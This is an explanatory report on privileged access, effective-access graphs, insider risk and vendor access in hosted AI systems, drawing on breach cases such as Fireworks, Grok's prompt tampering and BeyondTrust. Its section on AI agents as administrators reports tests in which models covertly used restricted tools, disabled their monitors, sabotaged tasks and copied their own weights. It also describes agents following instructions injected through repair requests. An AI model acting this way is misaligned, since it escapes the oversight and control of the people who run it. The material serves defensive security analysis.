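# Administrator access, support bundles and secrets management in hosted AI systems

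## What lies behind a hosted AI model, and who can reach it

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its users never see. People use it through a website or an app, or a customer's program sends it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, classes models offered in either way as closed, in contrast to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

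The model is one of many programs in a hosted AI system. People and other programs need access to start, update, monitor and repair it. An intruder who takes over that access can reach things that a message typed into the chat box normally cannot.

"Operator" here means the organisation that runs the service and its infrastructure, though some AI companies use the word for a business customer that builds a product on their API. One product can depend on several operators. Notion, which makes workspace software, offers an AI assistant but sent some of the work to Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly available models for others. Fireworks kept research machines with an outside cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders got into Fireworks twice in October 2026, once with the company's own internal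 credentials and once through that cloud provider. The case comes up several times below because it touched nearly every part of a hosted system.

### One request, step by step

When a user asks a hosted model to shorten a contract, the request arrives at a gateway, a server between the internet and the rest of the service. The gateway authenticates the sender by checking who they are, usually with a password or a key. The service then authorises the sender, which means deciding which models they may use, how many requests they may make and whose files they may access. After a login, the service usually issues a token, a string of characters that the user's program sends with each later request instead of the password. Anyone who steals the token can use it as the owner could, until it expires or somebody revokes it.

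Before passing the contract on, the service typically adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on how the model should behave, which the user does not normally see. The combined text goes to a serving machine that holds the model weights (the numbers the model learned in training) in the memory of its graphics processors. The machine uses the weights to compute the answer a piece at a time, a step called inference. It ordinarily needs both the weights and the contract unencrypted while it computes, so encryption on the disk and the network does little against someone who already controls the machine. Root access (use of a computer's unrestricted administrator account) normally gives that control.

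The answer travels back through the gateway, where a fault can expose it even without an attacker. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describe a fault that Google discovered on 23 September 2025 in the API of Vertex AI, its platform for hosted models. When customers requested streamed answers from certain third-party models, a limited number of responses went to the wrong recipients. The fault did not affect Google's own models.

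By now the service has probably stored traces of the contract. Services log requests for billing and troubleshooting, and some logs hold the full text. Monitoring programs check for breakdowns and abuse and may pass samples to human reviewers. Product teams may want another copy for statistics, and that copy can end up far from the original conversation. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*, the intruders at Fireworks obtained Notion chat transcripts connected with Insights, a feature that sorts users' queries to show companies how their staff use AI. On 2 November 2026 the incident was thought to have affected only synthetic test data, and what had actually leaked was not confirmed until 8 November.

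### The systems around the model

Operators usually pack the program that serves a model, along with everything it needs to run, into a container. A container works the same way on any machine and is isolated from the other programs there. A large service may run thousands of containers. Many operators use Kubernetes, an open-source program, to start containers, spread them across machines and replace the ones that fail. A Kubernetes cluster is the group of machines that one installation manages.

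Kubernetes is part of the control plane, the systems that create, configure and stop a service's machines and programs. Someone who controls these systems may not need to break into a serving machine, because they can start a new program with access to the same files. Administrators therefore give people and programs roles based on their jobs. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "may read logs" or "may restart servers".

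Containers need their own credentials, for instance to open the storage that holds the model's weights. Such passwords, tokens and keys are called secrets, and a secrets store is a service that keeps them and gives them to authorised people and programs. Secrets sometimes leave the store. At Fireworks, the intruders reached environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) in jobs that customers used to evaluate models. Drawing on the company's bulletins, David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that some of these variables contained API keys and tokens that customers had saved as secrets.

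The containers are produced by a build system, which turns source code into finished software, and stored in an artifact registry, a server that holds and distributes software packages, container images and model files. If someone secretly makes a change at either point, it reaches every machine that installs the result. The support desk is also a risk, because customers send it logs, screenshots and sometimes passwords, and support staff often have tools for looking into customers' accounts.

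### Four things worth protecting

An intruder in these systems may be after the weights, the users' data, the settings or the credentials.

Weights get the most attention, mainly because of what they cost. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, as saying that in some cases, though not all, a malicious actor with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. But a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware to run, so a criminal with a copy could not necessarily use it, though a state or a rival company may well be able to.

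A thief who copies the weights also escapes most of the restrictions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are in the weights, and whoever has the file can try to train them away. The copy doesn't include the filters and monitoring that the operator runs around the model, and no one can recall it.

User data is mainly what people typed. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the hack affected fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. That is only partly reassuring, because the transcripts still contained whatever users had put into them. If someone pasted in a working password, the intruder now has it, even if the transcript is later deleted. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos tested this risk by sending widely used AI services about two million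 prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, a newsletter that relays the results, says that third parties opened the addresses and used decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud. Dragos blames break-ins at providers, but also unauthorised reading of prompts by companies that resell inference, and careless data handling.

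Settings include the system prompt, the filters, the usage limits and the choice of model version. An intruder who can read them learns how the operator defends the service, and one who can change them may do more harm. Changing a few lines of the system prompt can alter the model's behaviour for every user at once, without any change to the weights, and switching off a log makes the intruder's other actions harder to detect.

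The simplest use of stolen credentials is to run models at someone else's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig cites Google's incident responders, who saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

A stolen credential can also lead an attacker to others, even if it gives only read access. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident* describes how this happened at Cursor, an AI coding company. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area that the two companies shared. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions. Some of the records contained unredacted credentials, affecting under 0.01% of Cursor's customers. The attacker used these to get into several of Cursor's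 software tools, and found archived code, some support data and credentials that users had sent to the support desk. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered build of a coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, which served it for about 11 hours to at most 5,000 users. Cursor says that the attacker did not reach its production environment or customers' code repositories.

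### The parties with access

The operator's own staff have the most obvious access. Engineers deploy models and repair servers, researchers train and test models, and support workers open customer accounts. How much access a company gives them depends partly on how fast it wants them to work. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who describe years of internal complaints. They say anyone there who could access the code could see the technical details of many company projects. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in protection against insiders as well as criminals and states. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is an allegation and concerns eavesdropping rather than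 model weights, but the case is relevant because a gateway lets trusted employees through.

Contractors do many of the same jobs for a different employer, including support and the review of flagged conversations. Such review may happen even when customers have been promised that their data will be deleted. PromptArmor, which tracks software vendors' use of AI, reads Anthropic's June 2026 terms as allowing human safety review for certain models with advanced cyber capabilities, even where a customer had a commitment to zero data retention. This is a vendor's reading of a contract, not evidence of how often such reviews happen.

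A cloud provider owns the machines and runs the software underneath the operator's own, so a security problem at the provider can affect the operator too. On 23 October 2026, the provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines had a security incident. The next day, the attacker used it to reach those machines and run an unauthorised program on them, and further customer data was lost.

Companies tend to accumulate secrets in the chat, ticketing, monitoring and other software they get from vendors. Testers looking for weaknesses got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat system, through vulnerabilities in third-party software, the newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #192*. An outside company can also create a risk when a customer gives it access to the customer's own systems. Uber had built a cloud environment for its AI vendor, and an attacker with the vendor's valid credentials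 read driver's licence data there. David writes that Uber's alerts never fired. Uber, Cursor and Notion all trace their incidents to Fireworks, though no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

Programs have access too. A program usually acts under a service account, an identity that belongs to it rather than to a person, and nobody notices if it works at night. AI agents are systems in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps itself. If an agent has wide reading rights, anyone allowed to ask it questions can use those rights through it. According to the court filing in the OpenAI case, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Agents can also be the intruders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing company to an autonomous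 agent system.

### Attacks through the interface

Much of the literature on AI security concerns attacks that need no more than an ordinary user's access. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that the model follows them when it reads the text. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to rebuild part of the model or to train an imitation (distillation). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats extraction as a separate problem from protecting weights against insiders and outside intruders. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security company Xint said a flaw in an OpenAI process let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. These traces are the intermediate steps a model writes on the way to an answer, and moving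 them could make a rival cheaper to distil.

Distillation produces an imitation that may be worse than the original model, while someone who steals the weight file has an exact copy. The defences also differ, since query limits and better model training don't stop an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password. However, an attack through the model can also reach the systems behind it when an injected instruction reaches an agent that holds real credentials.

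### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed and documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they did not take this as a sign of good defences. Some developers had committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, others had made no public security commitments, and research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

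The December 2025 finding needs an amendment. On 9 November 2026 Fireworks said that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David and the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險* ("Beware of AI security risks"), both specify incomplete model weights. An operator has therefore confirmed that intruders reached weights of some kind. It is unclear whether they took anything usable, because none of these accounts names the models or describes what was missing from them. Since Fireworks deals in openly available models, the files may well have been customers' adaptations of weights that anyone can download. None of the accounts reports the theft of a complete, leading closed model, so the December 2025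 finding appears to stand for that narrower claim.

The lack of public reports of such a theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data, then corrected the statement about models and datasets about a month later. The company had already noticed that breach and had outside investigators working on it. A spy agency that quietly copied a weight file would have no reason to tell anyone, and a developer that found out might prefer not to disclose it.

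## Administrator access: granted rights and effective access

To assess how easily someone could copy its model weights, an operator can start by counting the people able to do so. There are usually more of them than appear on the permission list for the storage that holds the weights, because people who aren't on the list often have some other right that gives them access.

Privileged access is the right to change a system or to read data that ordinary users cannot. An engineer who can restart a serving machine has it, and so does a support worker who can open a customer's account. Standing access is privileged access that someone holds all the time, whether or not a task needs it. If an engineer repairs the storage system two days a year but can read everything in it all year, a thief who gets her password can read that data on any day. Just-in-time access, which an operator grants for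 one task and soon withdraws, shortens the time during which a stolen password gives such access.

Effective access is everything a person or program can reach by chaining rights together, whether or not anyone formally granted it. It is harder to measure than granted rights because no single permission list contains it.

### Access as a graph

One way to work out effective access is to draw the system as a directed graph, in which arrows connect people, programs, credentials, machines and files. An arrow from A to B means that A can use or obtain B. If an engineer can log in to a build server, and the server holds a key to the storage area where the weights are kept, then arrows run from the engineer to the server, from the server to the key, and from the key to the weights. The engineer can therefore obtain the weights, even though nobody gave her permission to read them.

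For a person p, effective access is the set

R(p) = {v : a path of arrows leads from p to v}.

For an asset w, such as the weight file, the number that matters is the size of the set

S(w) = {p : w is in R(p)},

which contains everyone with any path to it. The permission list covers only people with an arrow straight to w. A computer can find S(w) quickly even in a large company, by starting at the file and following the arrows backwards until it finds no new points. Finding the arrows in the first place takes much more work. Some run in directions that nobody intended: when an administrator logs in to a machine that an intruder already controls, the intruder may be able to take her credentials, so there is an arrow from the machine back to her account.

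The model treats a path that takes five minutes and leaves no trace the same as one that takes a month and sets off alarms. It has no arrows for undiscovered software flaws. A plain graph also can't express two-party authorisation, where an action needs a second person's approval, because that requires an arrow that works only when two people use it together. So S(w) counts those who could reach the weights on their own through known routes, and doesn't estimate who would try.

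### How small rights grow in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which many operators use to run their containers, is a good example of this. *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, which its developers last revised for version 1.35 in January 2026, lists the rights that give more access than they appear to.

Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which administrators use to separate teams or projects. Suppose an administrator lets a developer deploy software by granting only the right to create workloads (the programs that the cluster runs) in one namespace. A workload can load the secrets in its namespace, so the developer can read them too. A workload can also run under any service account in the namespace, with all of that account's rights. If one of those accounts can read the model weights, so can the developer, even though none of the developer's own roles grants that access.

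This happens because the cluster checks whether the developer may create the workload, but not whether the developer could open each secret it uses. The guidance concludes that boundaries within a namespace "should be considered weak" and recommends separate namespaces for things that need different levels of trust. For an AI operator, that would mean keeping the account that loads the weights in its own namespace, where very few people can create anything.

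Several other rights on the list give more access than their names suggest. Permission to list secrets also lets its holder read their contents. One permission on the interface that manages a machine looks read-only but lets its holder run commands in every container there. Its use bypasses the audit log, the record of who did what, so an operator that relied on the log might never learn that anyone had used it. Other rights let their holder act as another user, issue tokens for a service account or hand out roles more powerful than the holder's own. Members of one built-in superuser group skip the permission checks, so removing their roles does not reduce their access.

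Effective access can also grow without new grants. A permission that covers "all resources" also covers resource types added later. If an administrator deletes a user but leaves the user's rights in place, anyone later given an account with the same name inherits them. The Kubernetes documentation therefore calls for periodic reviews to find leftover entries and ways that users could escalate their privileges.

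Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, written for customers of its hosted version of Kubernetes, recommends least privilege, which means giving each role only the permissions its task needs. It also refers administrators to the same list of escalation risks. The advice is sensible, but an administrator who checks roles one at a time can still miss an escalation path that combines three of them. Neither document measures how many clusters have these problems, at AI companies or elsewhere.

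### Counting who can reach the weights

The number of people who can access a model's weights can exceed the number who have been granted the right to read them. For example, a hypothetical operator's permission list names 12 people who may read the weights, but three other groups can get to them by a different route.

| Group | People | Route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised readers | 12 | Permission on the file itself |
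| Engineers who can change the serving software | 40 | The program they change loads the weights into memory |
| Cluster administrators | 25 | They can start a program under an account that reads the weights |
| Secrets store administrators | 15 | They can obtain the key that opens the storage |

If nobody belongs to two groups, 12 + 40 + 25 + 15 = 92 people have effective access, nearly eight times the 12 on the list. In a real company, some people would belong to several groups, so the total would be lower. It could be as low as 40, if everyone in the three smaller groups were also an engineer who can change the serving software.

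The count helps the operator decide what to fix. Suppose the operator finds that half the authorised readers on its permission list don't need the weights, and removes them. The total drops from 92 to 86. If it instead requires a second person to approve every change to the serving software, 40 engineers lose the ability to act alone and the total drops to 52. An auditor who checked only the permission list would recommend the first change but have no reason to suggest the second.

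The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND and led its work on securing weights, doubts that the head of any leading AI lab has 50 employees whom she could trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even if she did, and gave them all access, the chance that none of them stole the weights would be 0.98⁵⁰, a little over a third.

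The chance of at least one leak is 1 − qⁿ, where q is the confidence in each person and n is the number of people. With Nevo's 98%, the chance is 22% for the 12 people on the invented operator's list and 84% for the 92 with effective access. With 99.9% confidence in each person, the figures fall to about 1.2% and 8.8%. When the individual risk is small, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people.

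The formula is useful for comparing two ways of arranging access, but none of these percentages is a forecast of theft. Nevo's 98% comes from a thought experiment with no time period. The formula assumes that each person decides independently, but colleagues with a shared grievance may not. Many of the 92 people may also not know that they could reach the weights.

### Kinds of insider

Nevo's calculation concerns people who might choose to steal, but an employee can also do serious damage unintentionally. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, starts from the US government's definition of an insider threat, which covers anyone who uses authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

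A malicious insider intends to do something the employer forbids, perhaps for money, a new job or a cause. A coerced insider does it under threat, such as blackmail. A careless insider intends no harm but pastes a key into a chat channel or skips a review to save an hour. An outsider who has stolen an employee's account isn't an insider, though the company's computers treat him as one. In the first Fireworks breach, for example, the intruders used the company's own internal credentials.

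Separating these people is useful because a control that stops one may not stop another. A background check might turn up large debts, but it can't stop someone from using a stolen password. A physical login key stops many password thieves but doesn't slow down a malicious employee who has one. Two-party authorisation can even protect someone from coercion, since he can truthfully tell a blackmailer that he can't act alone. Removing paths from the graph works against all of them because they all have to use the same paths.

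An administrator can also cause harm without copying anything. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied others control of parts of it. An AI operator could face the same problem if one administrator locked everyone else out of the control plane.

Sorting real incidents into these kinds is difficult, because a log shows which account did something and can't show why.

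### The changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that answers users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt Grok used there, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours.

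More than a day after the May incident, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). An intruder or employee changed a setting in May, xAI also attributed the February incident to a modified prompt, and neither incident involved the theft of model weights.

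xAI already had a rule that somebody must review changes to the prompt. It admitted that its review process "was circumvented in this incident", a statement that appears in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). This is the difference between granted and effective access in a real company. On paper nobody could change the prompt alone, but at least one account had a path to it that didn't pass through the reviewers.

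It isn't clear what kind of insider was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI didn't say what happened to the people involved. The person may have wanted to spread a political message, or may have thought the change was harmless or that a manager wanted it.

xAI announced several remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reports. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, it also planned to monitor Grok constantly, in order to respond faster when its automated systems missed a problem.

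Of xAI's measures, only the extra checks address the cause, and xAI didn't specify what they are. They would work if they prevented anyone from changing the prompt without review, but they would achieve little if the same person could bypass them too. Publication lets outsiders see the prompt that xAI posts, but they can't confirm that it is the one running. Monitoring shortens an incident but doesn't prevent it. The May change came only three months after the February one, which is also a bad sign, because whatever xAI did in between left at least one way to change the prompt without approval.

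### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, uploaded 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, from Google's network to his personal cloud account between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to government figures reported by Courthouse News. The prosecution focused on 105 documents that it said contained trade secrets. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer.

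The documents described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train and serve large AI models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The list doesn't include model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then set up his own company in China. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He was therefore a malicious insider in the sense above, with a business motive.

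In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding, but reports of the amount differ: NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former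 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

At trial, the two sides disputed how many people could have done the same. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) summarises the defence's argument that Google hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep the documents secret. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. In the original indictment, however, the Department of Justice claimed that Google restricted the trade secrets to a subset of employees whose jobs related to them.

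These claims may not fully contradict each other, since the indictment covered four categories of secrets and prosecutors later expanded the case to seven. The guilty verdicts imply that the jury thought Google had protected the documents well enough to meet the legal standard, but they don't establish how many people could open them. If the defence's number is even roughly right, formally granted access was already so broad that nobody needed to combine rights to reach the documents. A Justice Department official said that Ding had "abused his privileged access", but a right shared with 160,000 colleagues would hardly count as privileged as this section uses the term.

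Access to design knowledge is also harder to restrict than access to weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, point out that such knowledge generally can't be isolated in one file. It is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. On an access graph, know-how has many end points, some of which are people, while a weight file may have only a few copies. This limits what we can infer about weights from the Ding case.

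The case is relevant to detection because the uploads went on for about a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also reports prosecutors' allegation that, while Ding was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his Google badge several times to make it look as though he was in the office. A badge reader records which badge was used and a login record shows which account was used, but neither can confirm who used it.

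### AI agents as administrators

An operator may also give an AI agent administrator rights so that it can restart failed machines or install updates at night. The agent is then another privileged identity on the access graph, with the same outgoing arrows as a human administrator.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat such a model as an insider, because it has authorised access and can take harmful actions with it. In tests, researchers have seen models covertly try to use restricted tools, disable the systems that monitor them, sabotage tasks and copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues also mention occasional anomalies in real use, but say that tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't necessarily predict behaviour in deployment. Their memo is about US government agencies, where most insider rules refer to "a person" and so may not cover a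 model. An AI company could easily have the same gap if its access reviews work from a list of employees.

The memo's further claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people seems too strong. An operator can run an agent through thousands of rehearsals in a copy of the real system before giving it any rights, record everything it does, and shut it off in seconds. No employer can do that with an engineer. But an agent works much faster than a person, and an operator may run many copies of it. These copies are likely to share the same faults, so if one would misuse its access in a certain situation, the others probably would too. Nevo's formula therefore doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that people decide independently.

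An agent also changes who else has access. Suppose the invented operator gives an agent the rights of a cluster administrator and has it read repair requests, which 500 other employees can file. Someone could hide an instruction in a request, as in the prompt injection attacks described earlier, and the agent might follow it. The graph gains 500 arrows leading to the agent, and the number of people with some path to the weights rises from 92 to as many as 592. These arrows are weak because the agent may well ignore the instruction. If customers can also file requests, people outside the company have a path to the weights too.

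Each kind of insider has a counterpart among AI agents. An agent might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, follow an attacker's instructions or make a mistake, and a thief might steal its credentials. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under the conditions in which they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even if a model tries to cause harm. The last of these matter most for an agent with administrator rights, because a test can't cover every request that the agent will read. The simplest is to withhold rights the agent doesn't need, such as the right to create new workloads if its job is to restart machines.

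### Is operator-side access the cheaper route to weights?

People who worry about administrators often assume that a thief could get the weights more easily through the operator's own systems than through the public interface. The argument for this has several premises, some stronger than others.

Nearly every hosted model needs a complete copy of its weights somewhere in the operator's systems to run, while its interface is built to return only answers.

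The next premise is that nobody can cheaply rebuild a model's weights from its answers. This is very plausible for an exact copy of a large model. But if a buyer would accept a weaker imitation, distillation may cost less than recruiting a spy, so the conclusion can only apply to exact copies.

The argument also depends on there being many paths to the weights, any one of which is enough for a thief. The graph example supports this for people. In an August 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo adds a technical reason. He calls the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure", partly because companies are rushing to market. He says that the built-in software of graphics processors usually goes unaudited, and that some widely used tools come with a warning that they aren't meant for secure environments. Some of this may have improved since then.

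A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a state or a rival company could offer an engineer several million for a copy and still save most of the expense. The engineer has to weigh the offer against the consequences of being caught. Ding's prison sentence was short, but his lawyers wrote that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and he may have to leave the United States.

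The weakest premise, which people tend to leave unstated, is that whoever can reach the weights can also get them out. Ding could move documents a few at a time, but the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. An operator that watches or limits outgoing data has a reasonable chance of noticing a transfer that size. An intruder might avoid the transfer by using the model on the operator's machines, but he would then depend on those machines and lose access when somebody found him.

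This helps to explain the most serious objection, which is that the known cases mostly involve something other than the theft of complete weights. Ding took documents, someone at xAI changed a setting, and the Fireworks intruders got mainly credentials and customer data. The incomplete models at Fireworks are the nearest thing to stolen weights. If operator-side access made complete weights so easy to steal, one would expect at least one confirmed theft by now.

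Defenders of the argument can reply that a skilled thief leaves no trace. Nevo cites the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers tampered with a company's software updates and had about 14 months of undetected access to their targets. The reply is fair, but it shouldn't count for much because the same reasoning could explain away any lack of evidence. Known cases are more informative, and in these, employees and intruders have repeatedly used trusted accounts to reach things that are easier to take or change than a weight file. The argument therefore supports the claim that someone who wants a complete copy of the weights would do better to go through the operator than through the chat box, but it doesn't establish that stealing a copy is easy.

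An operator can hire a team of testers to check, in part, whether an administrator could take the model weights out unnoticed. The testers get one ordinary administrator's account and try to take out a dummy file as large as the real weights.

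## Support access by vendors and cloud providers

Some of the people who can access an operator's systems work for other companies. An operator buys software that only the seller's engineers know well, and it usually rents machines from a cloud provider. When something breaks, giving the outside firm's engineers access is often faster than having them explain the repair over the phone. A small operator may also have no staff who can do the work.

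On the access graph, a vendor's account is another point with arrows into the operator's system. The operator can draw those arrows, but it can't see the ones that lead to the account from inside the vendor, such as those from employees who know the password or from the server that stores it. Suppose the invented operator gives a monitoring company cluster administrator rights, and 30 people there can use them. The number of people with effective access to the weights rises from 92 to 122, and the operator has to rely on the vendor for the figure of 30.

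### How outside firms get in

In a remote-support session, a technician sees and controls someone else's computer over the internet. The software needs extensive rights on that computer because its user often can't fix anything. In the hosted version of such a tool, the vendor's servers connect technicians to computers, so an intruder who controls those servers may also be able to start a session.

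A vendor may also have an account in the customer's system, with a username and password much like an employee's. Uber's AI vendor had valid credentials of this kind. These accounts are easy to forget because the vendor's staff aren't on the customer's payroll, and the customer may never hear when one of them leaves.

Programs connect to each other with integration tokens. When a company links a chat tool to its customer database, an administrator logs in to the database once and approves a list of permissions. The database then issues the chat tool a token, usually under the OAuth standard, and the chat tool's vendor stores it. Many integrations can keep renewing their tokens until somebody revokes them, so they have standing access.

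The cloud provider's staff don't need an account in the operator's system, because they run the machines and software underneath it. An engineer investigating why a machine keeps crashing may see what is in its memory or storage. How much she can see depends on the provider's internal rules and the design of the hardware.

### Why thieves go after vendors

Suppose an attacker needs a month to break into a typical company and ten months to break into a vendor whose access opens the systems of 200 such companies. Going through the vendor would then take about a day and a half per customer. Attacking the customers one by one would be faster only if the vendor were more than 200 times as hard to break into as each of them.

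An attacker who only wants one AI company's weights will attack the vendor if that is easier than attacking the company directly. An operator can also lose data because of the vendor's other customers. If a spy agency breaks into a support company to get at a government department, it may also look through other customers' systems.

### BeyondTrust and the US Treasury

BeyondTrust sells software for managing privileged access and for remote support. In December 2024 an intruder used its hosted remote-support service to get into computers at the US Treasury. *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (The Hacker News, 2025) summarises the investigation, which found that the intruder first used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to reach an asset in one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts. From there the intruder obtained an infrastructure key to a separate account that ran the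 remote-support service, and used it to reset local passwords on customers' copies of the service.

A long, carefully guarded password therefore protected a customer no better than a weak one. The US Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate that the intruder had used the stolen key to override the service's security, remotely access staff workstations and open unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

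The company noticed unusual activity on 2 December, confirmed it on 5 December and published an advisory on 8 December, according to a timeline in CyberScoop. It told the Treasury the same day, six days after the first signs. The delay may have been reasonable for an investigation, but the Treasury couldn't respond to the theft until it knew about it.

BeyondTrust counted 17 affected customers. The Treasury was the only US federal agency among them, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says Treasury was the only US agency breached via BeyondTrust*. Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's* cites Bloomberg's reporting that the intruders accessed more than 400 computers and 3,000 files, along with employees' usernames and passwords. They didn't get into the Treasury's classified or email systems.

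Part of the attack method is still unclear. BeyondTrust found two flaws in its own products during the investigation but, according to Cybersecurity Dive, had not specifically explained their role.

The same thing could happen at an AI company, whose IT department may well use a remote-support tool to maintain engineers' laptops. An intruder who controls an engineer's laptop can use whatever is open on it, which could include a session that administers the cluster. The operator can remove this path by having engineers administer the cluster only from separate computers that the support tool can't reach. The Treasury's experience gives some reason to think separation helps, although the reports don't establish what kept the intruders out of the classified systems.

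### The Drift tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to other business software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support cases. Drift uses AI, but the thief targeted these connections and did not need to attack a model.

The Record, citing Salesloft's description of the investigation, reports that an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. According to CyberScoop, when Salesloft published these findings, it had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

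From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thief then searched the stolen records for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens connected with Snowflake, a data storage service, and conclude that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. The thief deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still work out what had been taken.

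The theft affected hundreds of Salesforce customer systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025), far more than the 17 customers in the BeyondTrust case. The form of access probably explains some of the difference. A program can run the same few queries with hundreds of stolen tokens, while an intruder using remote-support sessions has to open and search one computer at a time.

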